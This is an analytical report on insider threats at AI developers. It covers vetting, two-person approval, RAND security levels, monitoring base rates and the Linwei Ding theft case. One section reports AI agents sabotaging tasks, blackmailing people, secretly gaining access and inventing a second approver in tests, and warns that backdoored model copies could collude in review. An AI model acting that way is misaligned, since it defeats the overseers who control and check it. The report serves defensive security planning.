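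In June 2026 the American government briefly restricted foreigners' access to a frontier developer's models. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

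Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said officials had told it of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that one narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, as The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports. Export specialists questioned whether remote access to a model counts as an export.

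On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction but did not mention Fable 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models four days later (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The government had not accused any of those employees of wrongdoing. For two weeks they could not use Mythos 5 without a licence, whatever their job or record, including anyone who might have helped repair the safeguards. Just Security, citing The Information, reported that officials had also considered barring foreign staff across the industry from frontier models before companies objected. A developer should therefore know which work would stop if its foreign staff suddenly lost access, and make sure someone else can do it.

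### The China Initiative

The United States has already tried a security campaign focused on one country. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Its successes included the case of Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who invited aviation experts to China to give paid talks and tried to obtain jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. A jury convicted him in 2021, and he received a 20-year sentence.

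But prosecutors also charged many academics with hiding Chinese jobs or funding, often without alleging theft. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review examined 77 cases and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants by then, though some of the others were abroad or still awaiting trial.

Several academic cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. In 2024 an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas. But a jury did convict Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offences.

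The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said that he had seen no sign of bias in its decisions but that the programme had created a harmful perception that it treated people with ties to China differently.

In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 American scientists of Chinese descent shortly before and after the initiative ended. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 42% were afraid to conduct research. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, and university staff may differ from AI engineers. A developer should still take this fear seriously, because a researcher who expects to lose her job over a Chinese contact has a strong reason not to report one.

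### A ban and role-based vetting on one team

Suppose an American developer has a team of eight working on an unreleased model. The developer could bar everyone who appears not to be a US citizen, or it could vet each person according to how much harm they could do.

| Team member | Ban on non-citizens | Role-based vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Training lead, a Chinese citizen with parents in Wuhan | Excludes him | Identifies the tie; he stays, with a second approver and a plan for threats |
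| Designer, an Indian citizen who works only on the chat window | Excludes her | Basic checks are enough |
| Safety researcher, a French citizen with no known weakness | Excludes her | She passes the full checks |
| Data engineer, a naturalised American with parents in Shanghai | Misses the tie | Identifies the tie; he stays on the same terms as the lead |
| Evaluation engineer, born in Ohio, with secret gambling debts | Misses the debts | Probably finds them |
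| Remote contractor, a North Korean with an American's identity | Misses him | Catches him when he must appear in person |
| Release engineer, born in Texas, who lies about payments from a competitor | Misses the payments | Probably misses them too |
| Training engineer, born in Iowa, whom a stranger will threaten next year | Misses the threat | Misses the threat |

The ban removes three people, only one of whom has a relevant weakness, and keeps five who could cause trouble. Role-based vetting finds four of the six weaknesses and removes only the impostor. A real team would have far fewer problems than this one, so the totals can't be used to estimate how many insiders either method would catch.

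The ban does have the advantage that if officials threaten the lead's parents, he can't alter a training run, because he has no access to it. A vetted lead could still alter one if his second approver were careless. If the company can't provide a reliable second approver, it has a better case for keeping him out of that job, but the same reasoning applies to the data engineer. The concern in both cases is that someone could threaten their parents, but only the lead would lose his job under the ban.

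Employers should consider nationality where the law requires it, and they can treat it as a reason to ask about relatives and travel. They should not use it as a substitute for asking, and they should ask all other staff the same questions.

### What a check at hiring cannot detect

Checks at hiring cannot detect threats made later. In CPNI's study of British insiders, only 6% had joined in order to do harm, so even a perfect test of intentions on the first day would have missed the rest.

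The engineer with parents abroad would have passed such a test. She was honest about her family, had no debts and wanted the company to succeed. Careful vetters could have identified the danger to her parents and given her the name of someone to call, but nobody could have known that the man would contact her.

Annual interviews do not solve this problem. If her training run lasts 60 days, a yearly interview has about a one-in-six chance of falling within it (60 ÷ 365 = 16%). Even then, she would have to admit to the threat while still afraid of the man who made it. The company can protect the run without knowing about him by making sure she cannot change the setting alone.

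## Require more than one person for changes to a model

Suppose the engineer with parents abroad needs a colleague's approval to change a setting in a training run. The man who threatens her then has to get the change past her colleague too, and she can truthfully tell him, "I can't do this alone." That is easier to say than "I won't" because it doesn't defy him.

Limiting what one person can do helps against insiders whatever their motive. A planted applicant or a paid recruit has to get each harmful change past somebody who doesn't share his aim, and an engineer with a grudge has to justify his change to a colleague who may not share the grudge. If an impostor has persuaded an employee to add a poisoned dataset, the employee may discover the trick when the reviewer asks where the data came from.

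Requiring more than one person to approve a change also gives attackers less reason to threaten anyone. Nevo suggests in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that people who could undermine the security of an important AI system on their own may need special protection. Removing that power also protects them, as long as attackers know they no longer have it. A developer can publish the rule, but not the reviewers' names, so that a threatened employee doesn't have to convince a blackmailer that it exists.

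The man could still tell the engineer to describe the change as routine, or to approve someone else's change without reading it. The rule protects her only if reviewers read what they approve and authors can't choose their reviewers.

### Six measures, and how they decay

Two-person approval means that a sensitive change takes effect only after a second authorised person has checked it. It works best alongside the other measures in this table, all of which can become mere formalities.

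| Measure | Failure it prevents | Cost to research | Sign that it has become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least access | An engineer deletes another department's files with a login he should have lost | People wait for permissions | Managers grant every request, and nobody removes unused access |
| Two-person approval | One person rewrites a chatbot's instructions at night | Changes wait for a reviewer, sometimes for hours | Reviewers approve long changes within a minute |
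| Records nobody can quietly alter | A saboteur deletes the evidence | Storage, and extra work for administrators | Nobody can say who changed a given setting last month |
| Traceable data | Someone adds documents after the filters have run | Researchers can't simply drop in a new dataset | Many files list their source as "other" |
| Evaluators independent of trainers | The person who damaged a model also marks its tests | Researchers wait longer for results | A failed test never delays a release |
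| Repeat runs | A run uses different settings from those the company approved | Computing power | Teams explain away every mismatch |

Least access means giving people only the permissions their current work needs, and removing those permissions when the work ends. Anthropic (2026) lists plans from October 2024 under which staff would get only temporary access to model weights, and would first have to give a reason and get an employee's approval. A developer worried about sabotage can apply the same rule to training data and the software used for marking.

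Two-person approval doesn't protect a model if one person can bypass it. RAND's report on protecting model weights (2024) warns against features that let someone force a change through or edit a file directly instead of using the normal tool. Someone at xAI apparently found such a gap when changing Grok's instructions. Companies still have to repair faults at 3 a.m., so they can let one person restore the last approved version at any hour but require two people for anything new. Under that rule, changing Grok's instructions would have required a second person, but one engineer could have restored the earlier version.

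A log is of little use if the saboteur can edit it. A common protection is to give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Altering an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the one used to calculate the next entry's. An administrator could hide the change by recalculating every later fingerprint, so the company should regularly send the latest one to someone the administrator doesn't control, such as an outside auditor.

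Fingerprints make data traceable too. The company records who supplied each file, who added it and which filters it passed, then takes the file's fingerprint. Just before training, software rejects any file that has changed since then or has no record. This would catch documents that an insider added after filtering, but not poison already in a file when it passed the filters.

Independent evaluators need their own manager and some tests that the trainers have never seen. They also need a second person to review their scoring software, because separating them from the trainers does not stop a dishonest evaluator.

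Repeat runs are the most expensive measure. Repeating the threatened engineer's 60-day run would cost another $30 million, while repeating one randomly chosen day from a saved copy of the model would cost $500,000, or 1.7% of the total. A different team should do this, using the settings in the approved record. One day is enough to expose a wrong setting that stays in place, but would probably miss a change that lasted an hour. The team also has to know how much untampered runs normally vary before it calls a mismatch suspicious. If the approved data was already poisoned, both runs will have the same fault.

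### The nuclear two-person rule

American rules forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both.

Under the Personnel Reliability Program, commanders and medical staff assess people before they start this work, keep watching for problems such as heavy drinking, and remove anyone they consider unreliable. In the mid-1970s the programme covered nearly 120,000 people and removed about 5,000 of them a year, or roughly 4%. Common reasons included drug use, alcohol abuse and poor discipline, so this was not a count of spies or saboteurs. At the same rate, a developer with 400 people in sensitive roles would move about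 16 of them to other work each year.

Both safeguards have failed in practice. In August 2007 airmen in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised. Several people in turn were supposed to check the missiles and didn't do so properly.

In 2013 the Associated Press reported that launch officers, who work in pairs, had twice broken the rules by leaving a blast door open while one of them slept. The following year the Air Force suspended about 90 launch officers at a base in Montana, some for cheating on proficiency tests and others for knowing about it. An officer who is cheating is unlikely to report a colleague for the same thing.

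Checking a colleague's work is also harder for AI developers than for missile crews. An officer can easily see whether a colleague is turning a key at the wrong time, but a reviewer may read every line of a change to a training run and still not know whether a new value is sabotage, a mistake or a good idea. Developers change their models far more often than crews launch missiles, so they have to keep the strictest checks for the changes that could do the most harm.

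### Careless review matters more than collusion

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI developer has 400 people who can change a model or its data, and each has a 0.5% chance of being compromised by malice, money or threats. The expected number of compromised people is two (400 × 0.005). If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one is about 87% (1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰). The company should therefore plan for a compromised insider, even though any particular employee is almost certainly honest.

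Suppose exactly two people out of 400 are compromised, both by the same attacker. One proposes a harmful change, and software picks a reviewer at random from the other 399. The chance that it picks the accomplice is 1 in 399, or about 0.25%.

Now suppose honest reviewers approve 20% of changes unread and catch every harmful change they do read. Then 20.2% of harmful changes will pass (0.25% + 99.75% × 20%). Removing the accomplice would lower this only to 20%, while halving the share of changes that honest reviewers approve unread would lower it to about 10%.

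Real reviewers also miss things. If they catch only half of the harmful changes they read, about 60% will pass. A saboteur can also try again if the rejected changes look like honest mistakes. If each attempt has a 20.2% chance of success, five attempts give a 68% chance that at least one succeeds.

Choosing reviewers at random is an important part of the protection. If people can pick who reviews their changes, a saboteur with an accomplice can always get approval, and one working alone can pick a colleague who approves changes without reading them. Specialist teams are at greater risk because few people can judge their work. If only ten people are qualified to review a change and one of them is the accomplice, a random choice will pick the accomplice 10% of the time.

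Adding a second reviewer would cut the share of harmful changes that get approved from 20% to about 4%, if both reviewers behaved independently (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). In practice, each may skip reading a change because they expect the other to read it. Giving one reviewer fewer changes and more time may work better.

A developer can estimate how often its reviewers approve changes carelessly by planting obvious errors, which can also show how long faults go unnoticed. If reviewers approve 10 of 50 planted errors, the rate is probably near 20%. Staff should know that these tests happen, and the company should use the results to reduce workloads before it blames anyone.

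### What RAND's security levels require

RAND's 2024 report set five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for protecting model weights. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five matching levels for protecting research ideas. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main staff measures for weights | Main staff measures for research ideas |
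|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access by role; a log of who opened the weights | None aimed specifically at staff |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Hardware security keys for sensitive work, but insiders are outside the threat model | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Two approvers for sensitive code; at most 20 people able to copy weights; an insider-risk programme | Formal compartments; screening of new staff; spot checks |
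| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | A 24-hour wait before changes to code that handles weights; a programme like the nuclear one | Two people for access to the most sensitive ideas; compulsory holidays and job rotation |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone | Government-cleared staff; nobody works in more than one top compartment |

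The 24-hour wait at SL4 is useful even when every approval looks genuine, because without it an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight. Compulsory holidays also help, because a colleague takes over the work and may notice something its usual owner has been hiding.

Both sets of levels deal with theft, but RAND notes that developers could also guard against tampering by extending one SL3 measure, the regular comparison of security software with a protected master copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on dividing research into compartments so that no employee knows everything. That makes theft harder but can make sabotage easier, because fewer people can review a change. If only three people may see a training method, its author has two possible reviewers. A developer can reduce this problem by clearing a few reviewers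 from other teams to enter the compartment.

Some experts RAND consulted wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found similar disagreement about whether the strictest measures are worth the harm to research and company culture.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, rates security at frontier developers as roughly SL3. If that is right, they should be able to stop many disgruntled employees but have much less protection against an employee directed by a capable state. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with the technology then available.

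### What companies and the EU promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, includes a plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. The policy also recommends that developers of very advanced models across the industry be able to stop even their chief executive and most privileged engineers from misusing or altering a model, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone.

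Anthropic's exclusion of some insiders from its ASL-3 security standard matters more for coerced staff. In May 2025 Anthropic amended the standard to exclude insiders who are either sophisticated or compromised by a state. Until then it had explicitly excluded only those who were both. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, but that alone does not extend them to the excluded insiders. If the man threatening the engineer works for a government, she probably belongs to the excluded group. Two-person approval may still stop her, but Anthropic does not claim that the standard would.

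OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, requires extra safety and security controls during the development of any model that has reached, or that OpenAI expects to reach, its "Critical" level of capability. This applies even if OpenAI never releases the model. The requirement does not specify which insiders the controls must stop, and the commentary describes the details as vague or missing. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, says OpenAI makes no concrete security commitments even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

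Nevo also criticises version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, for recommending only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 does not cover insider threats of any kind. The framework recommended higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Google DeepMind has since revised it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Its safety and security chapter requires companies to state which attackers their security should withstand, and these must include insiders. Its listed measures include background checks on people who could access unreleased weights, training about insider threats, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. It also treats sabotage by AI models as an insider threat. The chapter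 doesn't exclude any type of insider by name, but each company sets its own security goal, so how well its measures cover a coerced employee depends heavily on how capable an attacker it plans for.

### When AI agents write the code

Nevo cites claims by Google and Microsoft that AI writes up to 30% of their code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged that May. One engineer can now direct many AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision), and this can defeat an approval rule written for human authors.

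An engineer could tell an AI agent to write a harmful change and then approve the change herself. The record would show two names, hers and the agent's, although only one person was involved. The company should treat whoever instructs an agent as the author of its work and require another person to approve it.

Agents also produce more code than people can read. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team's agents propose 120 changes a day and its only reviewer has time to read 24 properly. If the reviewer must approve all 120 that day, 80% will go through without a proper reading. The team could instead reserve human review for changes to training data, run settings, marking software and releases, and leave the rest to automatic tests and AI reviewers. Agents must not be able to change the rules that decide which changes need a human.

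AI reviewers can read everything, but copies of the same model are not independent of each other. In the earlier example, the two compromised people had a 0.25% chance of meeting in a review. But if a backdoor makes a model both write harmful code and overlook it, review by another copy could fail every time. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns of collusion between models when companies use AI to assess other AI's risks. Using a different company's model as the reviewer should help, though models trained on much of the same data may share some faults.

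An agent may also invent the second person, as one did in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise. For sensitive changes, a developer can require the reviewer to touch a physical security key, which an agent cannot do.

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations should treat AI models with privileged access as potential insiders. They note that most official insider-risk rules refer to a "person" or "personnel", so an organisation can follow the rules and still have no plan for a harmful agent. They recommend testing models in the conditions where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if a model evades the tests and monitoring. Their memorandum is about government agencies, but an AI developer may have more reason to worry, because its agents can help train the models that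 replace them.

Their evidence comes mainly from experiments in which models tried to sabotage tasks, blackmail people or secretly gain more access. They caution that models that do this in tests designed to provoke it may not do so when deployed. In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, Martin and Mercer also support extending the definition of an insider from a person to any "entity". They expect AI insiders to be harder to detect than human ones, but acknowledge that few real examples have become public.

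Some protections for human staff don't apply to AI agents, which have no family to threaten or career to lose. Limits on access work for both, and are often easier to apply to an agent because the company can record everything it does and switch it off. Each agent should have its own account, only the permissions its current task needs, and a named person responsible for it. If it uses its engineer's login instead, it can do everything the engineer can, and the log won't show which of them made a change.

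## Monitor staff, and calculate how often the alarms will be wrong

Approval rules limit what one person can do to a model, but reviewers miss things, and determined insiders look for gaps. Monitoring can help a company notice what got past its other controls. But because very few employees are harmful, most of the people it flags will be innocent.

### What a company can collect

Google's monitoring is unusually well documented because prosecutors described it when they charged Linwei Ding, one of the company's engineers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google recorded when and where employees scanned their badges, the internet addresses they logged in from, and file transfers to services such as Dropbox. Employees had to report remote work from abroad, and Google automatically limited the network access of anyone travelling to certain countries,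 including China, North Korea and Iran.

The simplest alerts follow a fixed rule. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, Google's software was supposed to send its security team an "Impossible Location Signal". Other software learns each person's normal behaviour and flags departures from it, so an engineer who usually opens 40 documents a week might trigger an alert by opening 400. Many systems also add up weak signs and send an alert when the total is high enough.

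Adding up warning signs can mislead if they all have the same cause. When an engineer visits her sister in Seoul and finishes a report there, she logs in from a new country, on an unfamiliar network, at what is 3 a.m. in California. The software counts three warning signs, all caused by the same trip.

Colleagues notice things that software can't detect, such as a teammate who seems frightened of his phone or insists on making a certain change himself. The company should ask them what they saw, not whether they think he is loyal, because asking about loyalty will mostly produce gossip about unpopular people. File logs also wouldn't show a hidden recorder like the one an OpenAI engineer is accused of placing in a meeting room, which he denies.

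### Why sabotage leaves fewer signs than theft

A thief usually has to move information out of the company, while a saboteur may only have to do their normal job badly on purpose.

| What the records show | What it may indicate | A common innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many files go to a personal account | Theft | Someone wants to work at home |
| An employee opens documents unrelated to their job | Theft | They hope to move to another team |
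| Copying increases just before a resignation | Theft | They are saving family photographs |
| A training run uses settings that nobody approved | Sabotage | Someone repaired a fault and forgot to update the record |
| Data changes after the filters have run | Sabotage | Someone corrected a late error |
| An engineer always asks the same colleague for approval | Sabotage | That colleague knows the code best |

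The engineer with parents abroad would probably not trigger any alert about her behaviour, because she makes a routine change from her usual desk during working hours.

Comparing the approved settings with those in use would expose her change, and would expose the same change made by anyone else for any reason. To catch sabotage, a developer should therefore monitor changes to the model more closely than it monitors people. This also intrudes less on staff privacy, since a record of training settings contains nothing about their friends or health.

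### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are harmful insiders, and its monitoring software flags 90% of harmful insiders and 1% of honest employees. On average, it will flag 4.5 harmful insiders (5 × 0.9) and about 50 honest employees (4,995 × 0.01). Only about 8% of the people it flags are harmful insiders (4.5 ÷ 54.45), so a manager who treated every alert as proof would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

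This happens because harmful insiders are rare, and 1% of nearly 5,000 people is far more than 90% of five. With only one harmful insider, the share of alarms that are correct would fall to about 2%. With none, the software would still flag about 50 people, and all of those alarms would be false.

A second check helps a lot if it uses different evidence from the first. An investigator might, without mentioning the alert, ask an employee's project leader whether the employee needed the files for work. The table assumes that each second check identifies 90% of the harmful people who reach it.

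| Check | Harmful people still flagged | Honest people still flagged | Share who are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Second check that wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms | 4.05 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Second check that wrongly confirms 10% | 4.05 | 5 | 45% |
| Second check that wrongly confirms half, because it relies on the same records | 4.05 | 25 | 14% |

If an investigator only looks at the same login from Seoul and also finds it strange, that check belongs in the last row. Even a good second check will clear some harmful people. In this example, it raises the average number missed from 0.5 to almost one.

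A company can also improve the odds that an alarm is correct by monitoring fewer people. If it watches only the 400 who can change a model, and two of them are compromised, the same software will flag an average of 1.8 compromised people and about four honest ones, so nearly a third of its alarms will be correct.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the software judges each person. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest staff every month instead of once a year, the company will have about 600 false alarms a year. A security team with that many to investigate will soon start closing cases quickly.

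### The polygraph example

The US National Research Council made the same calculation for polygraphs, which record breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, including ten spies, and assumes a test that is probably more accurate than real polygraph screening.

If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,606 people would fail, and 1,598 of them would be innocent. Only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If they set a stricter threshold for failing people, to protect the innocent, only 41 would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass.

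The committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening staff. Passing a test can also create false confidence. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

Buyers of monitoring software face the same choice of threshold. A supplier can make its product catch more malicious insiders by lowering the threshold, but the product then also flags more honest people, so a buyer needs to know both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. False accusations can ruin careers, as some prosecutions under the China Initiative did.

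### How good the detection software is

There is little independent evidence about how well detection software works. Many academic studies test it on artificial records that Carnegie Mellon University created. One popular version imitates a company of 1,000 people, 70 of whom are malicious insiders.

Almost any product looks good when it is tested on a group with so many insiders. The software in the earlier example would correctly flag 63 people and wrongly flag about nine, so 87% of its alarms would be right. At the company with five insiders among 5,000 staff, only 8% were right. Buyers need to know what share of the test population was harmful before they can trust a supplier's accuracy claim.

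Ted Senator and colleagues used more realistic data in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), which analysed two months of records from about 5,500 employees of a company. A separate team had inserted simulated insiders into the records. The software ranked each day of each employee's activity by how suspicious it looked. In the best result, the top 50 entries were 65 times as likely to be malicious as entries chosen at random.

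That is impressive, but if only one entry in 10,000 were malicious, a list of 50 would contain an average of about 0.3 malicious entries (50 × 65 ÷ 10,000). The ranking would help analysts decide where to look first but would be far too weak to justify accusing anybody.

No one seems to have published an independent trial of such software at a frontier developer, or of whether it can tell sabotage from ordinary research. With legal advice and the knowledge of a few senior people, a developer can run a small trial of its own by asking two trusted employees to act out a theft and a harmful change in a test system, then counting how many other people the software flags that month.

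### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software that lets thousands of chips in a data centre train AI models together. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account and continued until the following spring. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) counted more than 500 files, and the later indictment counted more than 1,000. The figure of 2,000 that often appears in news reports refers to pages of trade secrets.

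He copied the material into the notes program on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs. The Wire China (2026) reported from his trial, where a member of Google's security team testified that this had removed details the monitoring software relied on, such as authors' names. The volume of data also helped to hide him. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day, according to The Wire China. If it had wrongly flagged one in 100,000, analysts would have had 60 false alarms a day.

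In June 2022 Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800). Starting in October, he spent almost five months in China and met investors for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for training large AI models. He did not tell Google about either company.

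On 24 November 2023 Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing at an event run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme. A week later, while still in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about employees, so the security team suspected that he was about to leave and recruit his colleagues.

An investigator called Ding by video at 9 a.m. California time on 8 December, when it was 1 a.m. in China. The investigator later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not appear to be in the office. Ding said that he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files in his possession, and the investigator closed the case.

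That same day, Ding's intern scanned his badge at the entrance to his office building in California, as she had on 4 and 6 December. He had asked her to do this while he was away. She testified that he had not told her about his start-up, and that colleagues often scanned each other's badges after Google required people to return to the office. If so, the attendance policy gave honest employees a reason to falsify a record that the security team relied on.

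Ding's laptop connected from China while his badge opened a door in California. The "Impossible Location Signal" was designed to detect this kind of mismatch, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag it.

Ding resigned on 26 December. About two days later, somebody outside Google told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his account within about an hour, searched its old records and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

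### The verdict and the sentence

Ding pleaded not guilty. His lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

To convict Ding of economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence and overturned the seven economic espionage convictions on 20 August, but upheld the other seven, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that Ding had merely developed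 "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison (the exact term is from NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*), followed by two years of supervised release. In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network while he was appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

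Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" at the sentencing. His August ruling had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026). Whichever description is fairer, Ding was not an expert spy and seems to have wanted a better career, so a company that looked only for foreign agents might have overlooked him.

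### Where Google might have stopped him

Google had several chances to discover the theft earlier.

| Date | What happened | What a better programme might have done |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Ding uploaded 129 PDFs to a personal account | Blocked large uploads to personal accounts, or asked him to explain them |
| October 2022 | He began a stay of almost five months in China | Asked about outside work before a long stay abroad |
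| November 2023 | He presented his company in public | Checked public business news for staff with access to valuable secrets |
| 4–8 December 2023 | His badge and laptop were in different countries | Called him the same day and asked where he was |
| 8 December 2023 | He denied having another job | Searched his earlier uploads before closing the case |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigned | Reviewed his file transfers that day |
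| 29 December 2023 | He deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop after losing access to his account | Locked the laptop and the account at the same time |

These chances are easy to see in hindsight, but plenty of honest people upload files to personal accounts, visit China or resign. By the interview on 8 December, though, Google already had a named suspect, so an investigator could have searched his old uploads in an afternoon without raising false alarms about anyone else.

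The case also shows why a company should not delete all its records quickly. In December 2023, Google could find uploads from May 2022 because it had kept the logs. A developer can keep records of file transfers and model changes for several years, and delete badge scans and location data much sooner.

### Ignored warnings and misplaced trust

Other organisations besides Google have collected warnings and failed to act on them. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford draw on nuclear security and other fields to describe mistakes that organisations repeatedly make. They warn managers not to assume that serious insider threats happen only elsewhere, that staff follow security rules, or that somebody will read warning signs correctly.

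Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Colleagues had heard him appear to justify suicide attacks. His superiors had doubts about his work but wrote favourable evaluations, and the Army promoted him. FBI investigators in San Diego saw emails he had sent to a preacher linked to al-Qaeda and asked their counterparts in Washington to look into him. Investigators there read the praise in his personnel file and did not interview him.

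Each group had part of the evidence, and the evaluations made the rest look less alarming. An AI developer can make the same mistake if a manager gives a difficult engineer a kind reference to move him to another team. The security team may later read the reference and conclude that a strange change to a training run was probably innocent.

Bunn and Sagan's example of misplaced trust is the assassination of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister. In June 1984 the Indian army stormed the Golden Temple, Sikhism's holiest shrine. Security officials then moved Sikh bodyguards away from Gandhi, but she wanted them back, including Beant Singh, whom she had known for years. On 31 October he and another guard, Satwant Singh, shot her dead. Beant Singh had swapped shifts with a colleague, and Satwant Singh had claimed to be ill so that he could stand guard near a toilet, which put them at the same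 gate.

Removing every Sikh guard might have saved Indira Gandhi, but it would have punished many loyal men for their religion. Barring guards from arranging their own postings would have made the plot harder without singling anyone out. An AI developer can get the same advantage by choosing reviewers at random.

### What monitoring costs the staff

Monitoring can reveal a lot about staff who have done nothing wrong. Login times may reveal insomnia, and badge scans may show which two colleagues always leave together. An employee's searches of the company's health insurance pages may reveal to the security team an illness that she has not mentioned to her family.

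Monitoring may also make staff behave worse. Chase Thiel and colleagues, in *Stripped of Agency* (2023), found that monitored American employees were more likely to report breaking rules. Since rule-breaking may itself lead to monitoring, the researchers also ran an experiment in which they told some participants that they were under surveillance. Those participants cheated more than the others, apparently because they felt less responsible for their conduct. Treating people fairly weakened the effect.

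Cheating on an experimental task is very different from sabotaging a model, so this is only weak evidence that monitoring creates dangerous insiders. But a company gains little by giving its staff another grievance.

A developer can reduce the resentment by telling staff what it records and why, who can see the records and when it deletes them. It should not use security records to measure how hard people work or how often they come to the office. It should also log every search the security team makes and have an outside auditor check a sample, because someone who can read everybody's messages is a powerful insider too.

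Monitoring meant to find the source of a leak can turn into surveillance of critics. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began secretly recording what several of its scientists did on their government computers, after a manufacturer complained that confidential information had leaked. The scientists had warned Congress that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The FDA said it was looking for leaked trade secrets, but the software also captured the scientists' messages to congressional staff, lawyers and journalists. A government inspector later found that the agency had reason for concern, but should have considered the legal limits before it started monitoring.

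### The arguments over leaks

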